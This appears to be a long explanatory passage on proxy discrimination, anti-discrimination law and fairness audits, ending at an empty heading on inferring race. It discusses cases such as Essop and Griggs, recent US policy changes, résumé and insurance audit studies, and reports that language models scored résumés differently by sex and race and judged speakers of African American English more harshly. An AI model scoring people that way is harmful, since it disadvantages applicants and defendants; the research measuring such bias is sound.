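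If race and neighbourhood are linked only by a common cause, as in the earlier example of a family circumstance, a lender can use the neighbourhood rating without violating counterfactual fairness. Under *Essop*, the lender would still have to justify the rating, just as if race had caused the difference.

The Home Office also worried that people who failed for unrelated reasons would benefit from the group's claim. Lady Hale replied that an employer can defeat an individual claim by showing that the person failed because they did not prepare or turned up at the wrong time. The employer can therefore contest the causal link for an individual, even though nobody has to explain why the group is at a disadvantage.

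The US Supreme Court used stricter language in *Inclusive Communities* (2015). A Texas non-profit complained that the state had directed too many tax credits for low-income housing to mostly Black inner-city areas and too few to White suburbs. The Court accepted that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, but it required "robust causality" to protect defendants from liability for "racial disparities they did not create".

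It is unclear how the robust causality requirement applies to a race-blind lender. The lender's use of neighbourhood created the gap in approvals, but it did so because segregation had already put the groups in different neighbourhoods. If the relevant disparity is the one in approvals, robust causality requires little more than a specific practice and proof of its effect. If the lender can avoid liability by pointing to segregation, hardly any neutral rule will be unlawful, because a neutral rule produces a gap between groups only when they already differ.

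The Office of Legal Counsel comes close to that second reading when it says that the practice itself must have caused the disparate impact, "not external factors or other employer practices". This is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, since Duke Power had not created the North Carolina schools that contributed to the disparity. The Office also assumes that a court can assign the gap to one link or the other. But because λ and α are multiplied, no share of the gap belongs to α alone.

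### When a proxy makes the discrimination direct

EU law generally allows no justification for direct discrimination, so a decision-maker can lose the justification defence if a court treats a feature as equivalent to the protected attribute. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people who had reached the state pension age swim free. That age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so a man of 61 paid and a woman of 61 did not. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, although the council had no hostile motive.

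Direct discrimination in law can be a wholly indirect effect in the causal sense, as a mediation analysis of this case shows. Among swimmers aged 60 to 64, the natural direct effect of sex is zero, because a man and a woman with the same pension status would pay the same. The whole effect, 100 percentage points, passes through pension status.

UK courts ask whether the criterion "exactly corresponds" with the attribute. Everyone the criterion disadvantages must belong to the group, but some members of the group can be unaffected. The council still lost even though men of 40 and men of 70 were no worse off than women of their own age. The Home Office's test did not correspond exactly with race or age, because some candidates from every group passed. Lady Hale thought that if all the minority candidates had failed, the case would have been closer to direct discrimination.

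The EU's Court of Justice asks whether the criterion is inextricably linked to the protected attribute. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* describes the Court's approach as intuitive and sometimes inconsistent. The Court has accepted such a link between pregnancy and sex, and between marriage and sexual orientation in a country where same-sex couples could not marry. In *WABE*, it held that an employer's ban on all visible political, philosophical or religious signs was not direct discrimination, because anyone may have a religion or belief. But it held that a ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be direct discrimination, because some religions require items such as head coverings. This ruling extends beyond criteria that correspond exactly to a protected attribute, since a ban on large signs also affects people who wear large political badges.

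*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* turns capacity and use into two legal tests. The proposed test for capacity is whether the criterion would have applied to the claimant but for the protected attribute. Pension age passes as a proxy for sex, because a man of 61 would have reached it but for his sex. An ordinary postcode would fail as a proxy for race, because people of other races live there too and a Black resident might well have lived there regardless of race. The race-blind lender's rule would therefore normally be indirect discrimination, which the lender can try to justify.

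Statistical association is a poor guide to this kind of link. In the Adult income data, the mutual information between sex and a person's relationship to the householder is only 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1, because several categories are weak predictors of sex. Yet "husband" and "wife" are gendered by definition, so those two values are almost certainly linked inextricably to sex. All 23 people in the data whose native country is Laos are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but a court would probably reject that link, because the sample is tiny and the Court of Justice refused in *Jyske Finans* to presume a person's ethnic origin from their country of birth.

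Criteria that are harmless individually can, in combination, have an inextricable link to a protected characteristic. If a school admitted only boys until a certain year, a rule that favours its former pupils above a certain age will favour only men. Courts have yet to decide how complicated such a combination can be and still count as an inextricable link, which matters a great deal for machine-learned models.

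A proxy counts as used only if it significantly influenced the worse treatment, though it need not be the main cause. In one UK case, a woman was dismissed after her relationship with her manager broke down. She argued that she would have kept her job but for her sex. The tribunal held that she lost it because of the breakdown, and that her sex was only part of the background. So a causal path from a protected attribute to a decision is not enough to establish direct discrimination, even when nobody has labelled anything on the path as acceptable.

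Once a claimant has proved capacity and use, accuracy is generally not a defence. The Court of Justice ruled in *Test-Achats* that insurers could not use sex to set premiums, even though sex helps predict claims.

US law defines disparate treatment more narrowly, requiring an intention to discriminate or an explicit classification by the protected attribute. Most scholars therefore assume that a developer avoids it by leaving the attribute out of the model, unless the developer chose the other features to disadvantage a group. Without disparate impact law, leaving the attribute out would usually be a complete defence.

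### Where the law and the formal definitions part

| Legal test | Link between attribute and feature | Link between feature and decision | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US disparate impact | Groups fare differently; the role of outside causes is disputed | A specific practice causes the difference | Job-related and consistent with business necessity, unless the employer refuses a suitable alternative |
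| EU and UK indirect discrimination | Groups fare differently, for any reason | The rule causes the disadvantage | Proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim |
| EU and UK direct discrimination by proxy | Inextricable | The proxy significantly influences the worse treatment | Generally none |

Demographic parity resembles the first step of a disparate impact case, but a rule can satisfy demographic parity and still be unlawful. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), an employer's written test screened out a larger share of Black candidates than of White ones. The employer argued that Black candidates had done at least as well as White ones in the final promotions. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence because the people who failed the test had lost their chance of promotion. Courts can therefore object to one term of λα + μγ even when the two terms cancel.

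Business necessity works somewhat like the label "resolving", but a court accepts it for a particular rule and a particular job, after the employer has produced evidence. The formal definitions require somebody to choose the labels first. Plečko and Bareinboim propose that the attribute's effect on the decision should match its effect on the true outcome, but neither legal system requires this. An employer must show that a feature is relevant enough, and a court might never calculate how much weight the feature should have.

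Some of the mathematical repairs are legally risky. The sceptic's repair, which subtracts points from White applicants, is an explicit classification by race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the Supreme Court held that New Haven needed a "strong basis in evidence" that it would be liable for keeping its firefighter exam results before it could discard them because of their racial pattern. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and argues that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, a lender that reduced the weight on neighbourhood to narrow the racial gap might break the law, but it would have a better argument if it made the same change to correct omitted-variable bias.

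The law on direct discrimination also depends on the counterfactuals that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject, since courts ask what would have happened but for a person's sex or race. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* acknowledges this criticism but follows the courts, which routinely compare claimants with hypothetical people. Under *Essop*, courts avoid the difficulty because they ask only what would happen without the rule.

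### The US government's retreat

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 in April 2025. The Justice Department quotes its objection that disparate-impact liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. That December, the department repealed parts of its rules for recipients of federal funds. The departments of Transportation and of Health and Human Services took similar steps in 2026. In July, the Education Department stopped treating school policies as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission abandoned disparate-impact cases in August, arguing that they exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination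 Cases*.

The EEOC has also withdrawn several documents. In October 2026 it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on job applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). In July it had voted two to one to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by race and sex. Employers have filed these reports since 1966 (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Having less of this data would make gaps between groups harder to detect, whatever legal test applies.

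The EEOC next plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths guideline. Its July agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The agency has since sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The other agencies that apply the Guidelines could continue to do so.

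None of this repeals the three-step test, which Congress wrote into Title VII. The EEOC (2026) says it can issue legislative regulations under Title VII only on procedure, records and reporting. Workers can still sue, and so can states under their own laws. The *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, issued in September 2026 by the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states, says that neither the President nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress. Some states are adding requirements, such as the testing rules for insurers in Colorado and New York. Ogletree Deakins points out that withdrawing the Guidelines would also deprive employers of an established method for proving business necessity.

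The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 2026 is the fullest statement of the case against disparate impact. It argues that because nearly every job qualification disadvantages some group, employers who fear liability will watch the racial results of their decisions and adjust them, as New Haven did. Since the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race or to push others into doing so, the opinion concludes that disparate impact is constitutional only as a way to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. It cites *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act in a similar way.

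On this reading, an employer needs only a rational business purpose, and courts should presume that aptitude tests, background checks and diploma requirements are job-related. The claimant has to offer an alternative that works as well and costs no more.

The attorneys general agree that disparate impact law can expose hidden intent, but they say it also exists to remove unjustified barriers that nobody intended. Charlotte Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* for applying the law to software. She says the legal test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Automated tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain, and a law that covered only intentional discrimination would be hard to apply in such a case.

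The Office of Legal Counsel opinion's reading fits the law badly, though the worry about incentives is reasonable and *Ricci* is a good example of it. *Griggs* imposed liability despite a finding that the company had no discriminatory intent. The Office replies that there was a serious risk of such intent, which is plausible given when Duke Power introduced the test, but the Court did not rest its decision on that risk. Congress then required employers to demonstrate business necessity, which sounds like more than a rational purpose. The opinion also has to add the words "an equally effective" in square brackets when it quotes the statute's third step.

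The proposed standard would also exempt most machine-learned rules. A model gives weight to a feature because the feature predicts the outcome in the training data, so the model's owner can nearly always name a rational purpose for using it. The exemption would cover features that predict the outcome only because they identify a group, and features that have far more weight than they would if the model included the protected attribute.

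The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts, and in *Ricci* the Supreme Court left the constitutional question open. Employers have to decide whether to keep checking their hiring tools for unequal effects, and Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion has complicated that choice. Ogletree Deakins advises them to continue, but through lawyers so that the results stay privileged.

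## Experiments that vary the attribute or the feature

An employer that monitors a hiring tool can compare selection rates, and it can also give the tool altered applications to see whether the decisions change. Such an experiment measures different things depending on what the employer alters.

Take the race-blind lender from the simplest model, with λ = 2 and α = −10.

| What the experimenter changes | What stays the same | Change in the score |
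|---|---|---|
| A signal of race, such as a name | Neighbourhood | 0 |
| The neighbourhood rating, by one point | Everything else | λ = 2 |
| Race, from White to Black, and the neighbourhood that follows from it | The applicant's noise term | λα = −20 |

Unlike the first two experiments, the third reveals the 20-point gap, but only because the experimenter has supplied α from a causal model or population data.

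### Names and dialects

In a field experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered newspaper job advertisements with invented résumés, randomly assigning each a Black- or White-sounding name. Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, reanalysed the 4,870 résumés. Employers called back 9.65 per cent of applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45 per cent of those with Black-sounding names.

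Because the names were assigned at random, they had no systematic connection with the rest of the résumé, so α was zero by design. The gap of 3.2 percentage points is therefore an effect of the name, and the experiment could not have detected indirect discrimination through education or address. The effect of the name may not be due to race alone, because a name can also suggest how well off or well educated an applicant's parents were, and an employer's prejudice about class would add to the gap.

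Dialect can also reveal a writer's race. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models texts in African American English and in Standardized American English without mentioning the writers' race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them and sentence them to death in hypothetical trials. Dialect is a feature that depends on race, so this experiment measures its weight, λ. The newest model tested was GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced.

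### What the applicants deserved

A callback gap doesn't show whether employers rejected Black applicants they should have called or called White applicants they should have rejected. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues define the *desert decision* as the one an applicant deserves on the basis of actions, effort or ability. Nobody observes this decision, so they make three assumptions:

- Among applicants with the same résumé, the deserved decision doesn't depend on the name.
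- Employers never call back an undeserving applicant with a Black-sounding name, and never reject a deserving one with a White-sounding name.
- Some other variable affects what applicants deserve but not how often employers depart from it. Here it is the grade, high or low quality, that the experimenters gave each résumé.

Let p be the share of applicants who deserve a callback, d the share of deserving Black-named applicants whom employers reject, and g the share of undeserving White-named applicants whom they call. Then

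callback rate for Black-sounding names = p(1 − d)

callback rate for White-sounding names = p + (1 − p)g.

Because p differs between the two quality grades and d and g do not, the four callback rates are enough to solve for the four unknowns. Suppose 10 per cent of low-quality applicants and 20 per cent of high-quality ones deserve a callback. If employers reject a quarter of the deserving Black-named applicants, the gap in callback rates is 2.5 percentage points at low quality and 5 at high quality. If they instead call 5 per cent of the undeserving White-named applicants, the gap is 4.5 points at low quality and 4 at high quality. A gap that widens with quality is therefore a sign that employers are rejecting deserving Black-named applicants.

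Zhang and colleagues estimate that 1.61 per cent of the employers' decisions differed from the deserved ones (95 per cent confidence interval 0.85 to 2.36). This estimate adds little to the original result. Each kind of name appeared on half of the résumés, and under the second assumption every wrong decision widens the 3.2-point gap, so the share of wrong decisions must be about half the gap.

The estimates of g are close to zero for almost every résumé, so most of the unfairness consisted of rejecting deserving Black-named applicants. The estimates of d are also mostly close to zero, but between 100 and 200 résumés have values around 0.6, nearly all for sales representative jobs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that jobs with a lot of customer contact leave more room for discrimination. This is plausible, but at the overall callback rate of 8 per cent, a group of that size would receive only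 8 to 16 callbacks, too few to measure d precisely.

The third assumption is hard to defend. Zhang and colleagues argue that employers never saw the quality grade, so it could not have affected how much they discriminated. But their method also requires the grade to predict callbacks among résumés with the same recorded features, and employers can respond only to what they see. So the grade must reflect something on the résumé that the data don't record, and that might also affect how much employers discriminate. Zhang and colleagues report that mild or moderate violations of their assumptions change the results little, but severe ones can change them substantially.

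With g close to zero, the "deserved" callback rate is almost the same as the rate for White-sounding names. If employers applied an irrelevant requirement to everybody, as Duke Power did by requiring a diploma, the method would treat the resulting rejections as deserved. It can detect unequal treatment of equal résumés, but not employers giving too much weight to a neutral feature.

Zhang and colleagues also compared their rule with models that predict the actual callbacks, keeping the total number of callbacks the same. Among the Black-named résumés that their rule selected, a model that used the name rejected 65 per cent and a model that ignored it rejected 34 per cent. Because the names were random, ignoring them doesn't shift weight onto other features, whereas dropping race did in the example of the loan officers. But the model that ignores names still learns from callbacks that employers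 wrongly withheld, so it underrates résumés for the jobs where that happened most.

### Changing a person's history

An experimenter who changes more than a name has to specify what else would have been different. Alvarez and Ruggieri use a causal model to work this out, as in the earlier example of the woman whom a bank rejected. Their method, counterfactual situation testing, compares the bank's rejection rate for women with finances like hers with its rate for men with finances like those she would have had as a man, according to the model. A higher rate for the women indicates possible discrimination. Ordinary situation testing uses men with finances like her actual ones.

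They tried both methods on 5,000 simulated loan applicants, 1,712 of them women, in a world where being a woman lowers a person's salary and bank balance. The bank ignores sex and approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance exceeds $225,000. They also applied an invented admission rule to the law student records that Kusner and colleagues had used. The rule considers only grades and test scores and admits 2.3 per cent. With groups of 15, the methods found these numbers of cases:

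| Data and attribute | Ordinary matching | Matching on the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated loans, sex | 55 | 288 |
| Law school, race | 33 | 256 |
| Law school, sex | 77 | 78 |

In the loan cases that only the new method found, the bank had rejected 92 per cent of the women and 99 per cent of the men with similar finances, so ordinary matching showed no disadvantage. But the bank had rejected only 5 per cent of the men who resembled the women's counterfactuals. In the law school data, the two methods give nearly the same results for sex because α is close to zero, so a woman's counterfactual closely resembles her.

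The 55 cases that ordinary matching found are misleading because they arose only from inexact matches. A man with exactly the same finances as a woman would always have got the same decision. On average, the women in these comparisons were just below the bank's approval line, and the men had slightly more money and were just above it.

The new method also finds cases that counterfactual fairness does not. In the loan data, 376 women were rejected but would have been approved if they had been men. When Alvarez and Ruggieri included each woman and her counterfactual in the groups, their method found all of these women and 44 more. The additional women were borderline cases. Their own decisions would have been the same if they had been men, but their neighbours fared worse than their counterfactuals' neighbours. Alvarez and Ruggieri conclude that a counterfactually fair model can still discriminate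 against an individual. That seems a strained description when the woman's own decision would not have changed, although the comparison does show that the rule disadvantages people like her.

Combining attributes also changes the result. In the law school data, Alvarez and Ruggieri found 130 cases when they treated being a non-White woman as a single attribute, but 8 when they tested race and sex separately and required a disadvantage on both. Most of the 130 women showed a large disadvantage by race but almost none by sex, so they failed the separate test for sex.

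Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that their test can sound like "a self-fulfilling prophecy". It detects discrimination when the attribute affects the features strongly enough and the rule gives those features enough weight. The first condition depends on the causal model, so a bank can reject the finding by rejecting the model. It can also accept the model and still argue that using salary is justified.

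### Résumés drawn from a population

An experimenter can reproduce the differences between groups in a whole population instead of inventing one person's history. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) built 60,884 artificial résumés for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. They took sex, race, age, state and education from a 2023 US census survey of people aged 18 to 44 who already worked in these occupations. They predicted years of experience from a long-running household survey. First names came from birth records for each sex and age, and surnames came from census figures for each race. Fixed rules then turned each profile into a résumé with invented schools and employers.

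Four language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) scored the résumés as text. Four vision-language models (Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) scored pictures of the résumés with and without an artificial photograph of the applicant. Each model rated the applicant's suitability for the job from 0 to 100. All these models are well behind the best available in late 2026.

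Yu and colleagues split the indirect effect into one part through job qualifications and another through demographic proxies. They count education and experience as qualifications, and first name, surname and state as proxies. Either set may influence the other, so the size of each effect depends on which set the analyst changes first. Yu and colleagues therefore average over the two orders. They call the path through proxies legally impermissible, but accept that other analysts might sort the features differently.

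With five occupations, three formats, two attributes and four models for each format, there were 120 cases. The total effect exceeded 3 points in only three of them. The table gives some of the effects of sex. Positive numbers are effects in men's favour, and brackets mark estimates whose 95 per cent confidence interval includes zero.

| Model and job | Total | Direct | Through proxies | Through qualifications |
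|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, software developers | (−0.03) | −0.88 | −0.78 | 1.63 |
| Llama, schoolteachers | 0.98 | (0.09) | (0.05) | 0.83 |
| Gemini, accountants, text | 1.08 | 5.25 | −6.21 | 2.03 |
| InternVL, construction labourers, no photo | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.07 | (0.01) |
| InternVL, construction labourers, with photo | 7.16 | 7.36 | −0.39 | 0.19 |

In six cases, including GPT-4o-mini's scores for software developers, the direct and indirect effects had opposite signs and cancelled out, so there was no detectable total effect. In another six, including Llama's scores for teachers, the difference came only through qualifications, and in six more it came only through proxies. Both proxies and qualifications had a detectable effect in 53 cases.

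In the 80 cases without a photo, the résumé never stated the applicant's sex or race, yet Yu and colleagues still found a direct effect in 49 of them. They conclude that the models infer the attribute from features such as names and then use it, so removing explicit demographic information isn't enough.

The conclusion about removal is reasonable, but these effects are probably not direct. An effect that passes through a name is indirect by the paper's own definition. In a text résumé, sex can affect the model's output only through the name, state, education and experience. If the analysis had recorded these features exactly, the direct effect would be zero.

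The most likely explanation is that the analysis lost detail. To keep the estimates stable, Yu and colleagues sorted first names into male, female and neutral groups and reduced seven levels of education to three, which put associate's and bachelor's degrees in the same group. If more men than women in an occupation had bachelor's degrees, a model that favored those degrees could appear to discriminate directly against women.

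Another problem is that few men have typically female names. To separate the direct effect from the effect of names, the analysis has to estimate how a model would score such men from very few examples. This may explain the large, opposite estimates for Gemini's scores for accountants. Adding the direct and proxy effects together avoids some of these difficulties. In GPT-4o-mini's scores for software developers, this combined effect favoured women by 1.7 points, which still nearly cancels out the 1.6 points by which qualifications favoured men.

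The photographs provide better evidence of a direct effect because they let sex affect the model's output without acting through any of the recorded features. Adding them noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. The largest increase was in InternVL's scores for construction labourers, where the effect rose from 0.14 to 7.36 points in favour of men. The photographs may also have differed in hairstyle, glasses or other details that the experimenters did not control.

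The artificial population differs from real applicants in ways that matter for proxies. First names depend on sex and age but not on race, so the distinctively Black first names used in field experiments are no more common among Black applicants than among other applicants of the same sex and age. Addresses matter only through the state, so the population can't be used to test for redlining between neighbourhoods. The population also consists of people who already have the jobs. If employers demanded more of women before hiring them, the women in these data would be better qualified than the women who apply. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested whether their method recovers a bias of known size, which they could do by building one into a model.

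### Generating people without the gap

Language models also generate profiles of fictional people, such as applicants for testing an employment service. In *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) propose a way to remove effects of sex or race from these profiles. Their system identifies the characteristics mentioned in a request, fits a statistical model to survey data on them, and obtains a causal graph from a library or a language model. The user chooses which effects to remove and which causal paths to allow. The system then adjusts the data, draws a profile from the adjusted population, and prompts the language model to write a story with those values.

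The adjustment changes the attribute's influence on each person's features but preserves their rank. For instance, a woman who earns more than 70 per cent of comparable women is given the salary of a man who earns more than 70 per cent of comparable men. This is similar to changing the applicant's race in the linear model while keeping the same noise term.

Okanović and colleagues tested four language models on three US surveys and one synthetic population. When they removed all effects, the average gap in final outcomes such as salary or diabetes fell from 6.56 percentage points in the original data to 0.54 in the stories. The average gap in intermediate outcomes such as employment or obesity fell from 8.65 to 0.64. The remaining direct, indirect and spurious parts were each below 0.7 points on average, so large effects weren't cancelling out to produce the small gaps.

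Allowing a path leaves part of the gap in place. In the synthetic population, women were 9.27 percentage points more likely than men to earn under $50,000. When Okanović and colleagues allowed the effect of sex that passes through education and removed the rest, a gap of 4.15 points remained. An analyst who allows both education and employment can calculate the permitted effect without extra assumptions. Allowing employment alone requires stronger assumptions, such as the preservation of ranks, because education affects employment.

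These results depend on the graph and on survey data that represent the right population. They also show little about the language models' own biases, because the models only had to put the values they were given into words. According to an automated annotator, they did so correctly at least 98.7 per cent of the time. A model that writes balanced stories in this way could still score real applicants unfairly, and its stories could still contain stereotyped wording.

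Removing all effects also means that salary is no longer a proxy for sex among people of the same age, because α is zero. If a user supplies a person's age, education, job and salary and asks for the person's sex, the system chooses it from age alone. The profiles are therefore unsuitable for detecting indirect discrimination, because a hiring tool that gives far too much weight to previous salary would show no gap between men and women of the same age.

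## Audits of decisions about real people

An experiment shows how a rule responds to an altered application, but regulators also want to know how firms have treated actual customers. One common method is to fit a regression to a firm's decisions twice, first without race and then with it. If adding race changes a feature's coefficient, the feature was picking up part of the association between race and the decision.

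### Adding race back to the regression

The US Federal Trade Commission made this comparison in a 2007 report on credit-based insurance scores, which car insurers calculate from customers' credit records. Fei Huang and Giles Hooker cite the report as a federal precedent in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*. The Commission modelled the cost of claims with and without controls for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income. It found that the scores predicted claims and that Black and Hispanic customers were more likely to have low scores. The scores still predicted claims well with the controls, and only a small part of their effect came from acting as proxies for race or ethnicity.

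The Commission regressed claims, T, whereas newer audits often regress prices, Y. The choice of outcome can change the result. In the earlier example of a health insurer that ignored sex, adding sex to a regression of claims lowers the coefficient on smoking from 160 to 100, but in a regression of the insurer's prices the coefficient stays at 160, because smoking alone determines the price.

In general, if a linear pricing rule does not use race and the auditor has all its inputs, a regression of its prices on race and those inputs will show no shift by race, however much the rule relies on proxies. A shift can appear if the rule is not linear or the auditor lacks some inputs, but it then partly reflects the auditor's simplifications.

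### The rules in Colorado and New York

Colorado's *Senate Bill 21-169*, enacted in 2021, prohibits insurers from using external consumer data, such as credit scores, purchasing habits and educational attainment, in a way that unfairly discriminates. Unfair discrimination includes using data that correlate with a protected attribute and lead to a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that attribute, if the outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice". This condition resembles Plečko and Bareinboim's proposed limit on the effect along an allowed path, but the statute gives no formula for it.

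In September 2023, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* set out a test for life insurers. An insurer would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then check whether it refused Black, Hispanic or Asian and Pacific Islander applicants more often, or charged them more, than White applicants. It could control for age, gender, tobacco use, and the type and amount of cover. If a difference was statistically significant and reached 5 percentage points for approvals or 5 per cent for premiums, the insurer would have to look for the variables responsible.

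Under the draft, the insurer would fit one regression with all its variables and another that added race. If the coefficient of any external variable showed "a difference", the variable would count as unfairly discriminatory and the insurer would have to remedy it. The draft sets no minimum size for the difference, and in real data coefficients nearly always move a little when a variable is added. The direction of the shift doesn't matter either, so a variable would fail even if its coefficient grew when race was added. Yet because the regressions explain decisions and prices, an insurer with a linear, race-blind pricing formula could pass while relying heavily on proxies.

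Colorado has not adopted this test. In October 2025, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from describing their testing in that year's reports but said they should do so in later reports. The regulator reissued the bulletin in June 2026. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the exemption now lasts until the regulator adopts testing rules and also covers car and health insurers. The state's rules on governance and risk management still apply.

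In July 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services issued final guidance asking insurers to evaluate how far their external data correlate with protected classes (Mayer Brown, 2024). An earlier proposal would have made them show that the data did not serve as a proxy for a protected class. Under the final guidance, insurers that find a correlation that may result in unlawful discrimination should consider whether a "legitimate business necessity" requires them to use the data. The guidance doesn't prescribe a statistical method.

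The two approaches can give different results for the same feature. In the health insurance example, smoking correlates with sex, so New York's guidance would require an insurer to consider whether using smoking is justified, even at its accurate weight of 100. An insurer applying the shift test to claims would examine only the extra 60.

### Thirty-four car insurers in Illinois

Huang and Hooker applied the shift test to quotes that ProPublica gathered from 34 car insurers in Illinois. Each insurer quoted an annual liability premium in 923 zip codes for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old female teacher with a 2016 Toyota Camry, excellent credit and no accidents.

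In 104 of the zip codes, at least half of the residents were not White. Quotes there averaged $482, compared with $356 in the other zip codes, a difference of 35.5 per cent. The state's figures for the average cost of claims per insured vehicle, which the paper calls "state risk", were only 11.6 per cent higher in the 104 zip codes.

Huang and Hooker first tested *conditional demographic parity*, which requires equal prices for groups with the same legitimate risk factors. They controlled for state risk and for whether the zip code was in Chicago. Every insurer's quotes were still higher in the minority zip codes, by $34 to $158 a year, or 9 to 43 per cent.

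Under an ordinary significance test, a firm counts as fair unless the data show otherwise, so it can pass simply because the sample is small. Huang and Hooker reversed the burden of proof with an *equivalence test*, which an insurer passed only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for its gap lay within set limits. The price ratio had to be between 0.8 and 1.25, and the gap had to be no more than 5 per cent of the average premium, or $18.51. All 34 insurers failed. The choice of limits matters, because 17 of them met the ratio limit, which comes from the four-fifths guideline, and failed only the 5 per cent limit.

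### Why the usual standard errors fail

A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary from one sample to another. The textbook formula for it treats the residuals, the parts of the prices that the regression doesn't explain, as random noise with the same spread everywhere. But pricing software gives the same driver at the same address the same quote every time. The residuals therefore come from parts of the insurer's formula that the auditor's simpler equation misses, such as a surcharge for a particular territory.

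The only uncertainty is over which addresses were sampled. If the auditor's equation fits minority zip codes worse than others, the estimated gap depends heavily on which minority zip codes are in the sample, and the textbook formula overstates the estimate's precision. The formula understates it if the equation fits those zip codes better. Huang and Hooker used a "sandwich" formula, which accounts for where the residuals are large. The corrected standard errors for the price gap were 0.69 to 1.78 times the textbook ones. The gaps were large enough for an ordinary significance test to detect with either formula.

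The choice of formula mattered far more for the coefficient shift. Let φ be the coefficient on state risk in a regression without the minority indicator, and φ′ the coefficient with it. The variance of the shift is

Var(φ − φ′) = Var(φ) + Var(φ′) − 2Cov(φ, φ′).

Huang and Hooker say that the standard practice is to treat the two estimates as independent, which leaves out the last term. But both estimates come from the same quotes and rise and fall together, so most of their variation cancels when we subtract one from the other. Including the last term made the standard errors 92 per cent smaller on average. In the table, z is the shift divided by its standard error, and a shift is significant if z exceeds 1.645.

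| Insurer | Price gap | Shift in coefficient | z, usual formula | z, corrected | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Property & Casualty | $158 | 12.5% | 1.34 | 15.73 | yes |
| Farmers Automobile | $127 | 22.2% | 1.07 | 12.59 | yes |
| Metropolitan Group | $120 | 9.3% | 0.96 | 11.59 | no |
| Geico Indemnity | $70 | 10.2% | 0.58 | 7.09 | yes |
| USAA Casualty | $35 | 11.5% | 0.37 | 4.53 | yes |
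| Garrison | $34 | 7.8% | 0.32 | 4.00 | no |

No insurer had a significant shift under the usual formula, but all 34 did under the corrected one. Huang and Hooker flagged the 16 whose coefficient also shifted by more than 10 per cent, a threshold they chose themselves.

The correction is right whether or not prices are deterministic, because two regressions on the same data share any random noise, and it would be wrong to treat them as independent. The problem doesn't arise under Colorado's draft, because an insurer following it would count any difference and would not calculate a standard error for the shift.

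### What the Illinois shifts mean

The 34 significant shifts add little evidence beyond the 34 price gaps. Under the omitted-variable bias formula, each insurer's shift equals its price gap multiplied by the slope from regressing the minority indicator on the other variables. This slope is the same for all insurers because they gave quotes for the same 923 zip codes. The published figures imply that it is about 0.09, with prices and risk measured in logarithms. Any insurer with a price gap must therefore also have a shift about an eleventh as large.

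The 10 per cent threshold adds a new criterion, but it doesn't clearly measure discrimination. It compares the shift with the coefficient on state risk, so an insurer whose prices barely respond to state risk is easier to flag. USAA Casualty was flagged with a gap of $35, while Metropolitan Group, with a gap of $120, was not. USAA Casualty's prices responded only about a quarter as strongly to state risk as Metropolitan Group's.

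State risk is also an odd candidate for a proxy because it is an average of claims costs, and so a rough measure of T, the true outcome. Huang and Hooker treat it as a legitimate control in the first test and as the suspected proxy in the second because it was the only rating variable in the public data. The insurers may not have used it. With the insurers' own variables, an auditor could test features such as credit scores or territories separately.

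The price gaps are more informative, although they compare places instead of people. If the insurers ignore race, a Black driver and a White driver in the same zip code with the same record get the same quote. To find the gap between groups, we would also need to know where members of each group live. Suppose quotes are $100 higher in minority zip codes, where 60 per cent of minority drivers and 10 per cent of White drivers live. Minority drivers would pay $50 more on average, which is again λα.

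The claims data are also crude. They cover 2012 to 2014, while the quotes are from 2017, and they average over all insurers. The insurance industry objected to ProPublica's original analysis because a state average can't represent each insurer's risks. An insurer could answer the audit by showing that its own customers in minority zip codes cost more than the state average suggests. But all 34 companies would have to show this for the overall pattern to disappear, which seems unlikely.

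### Inferring race from names and addresses

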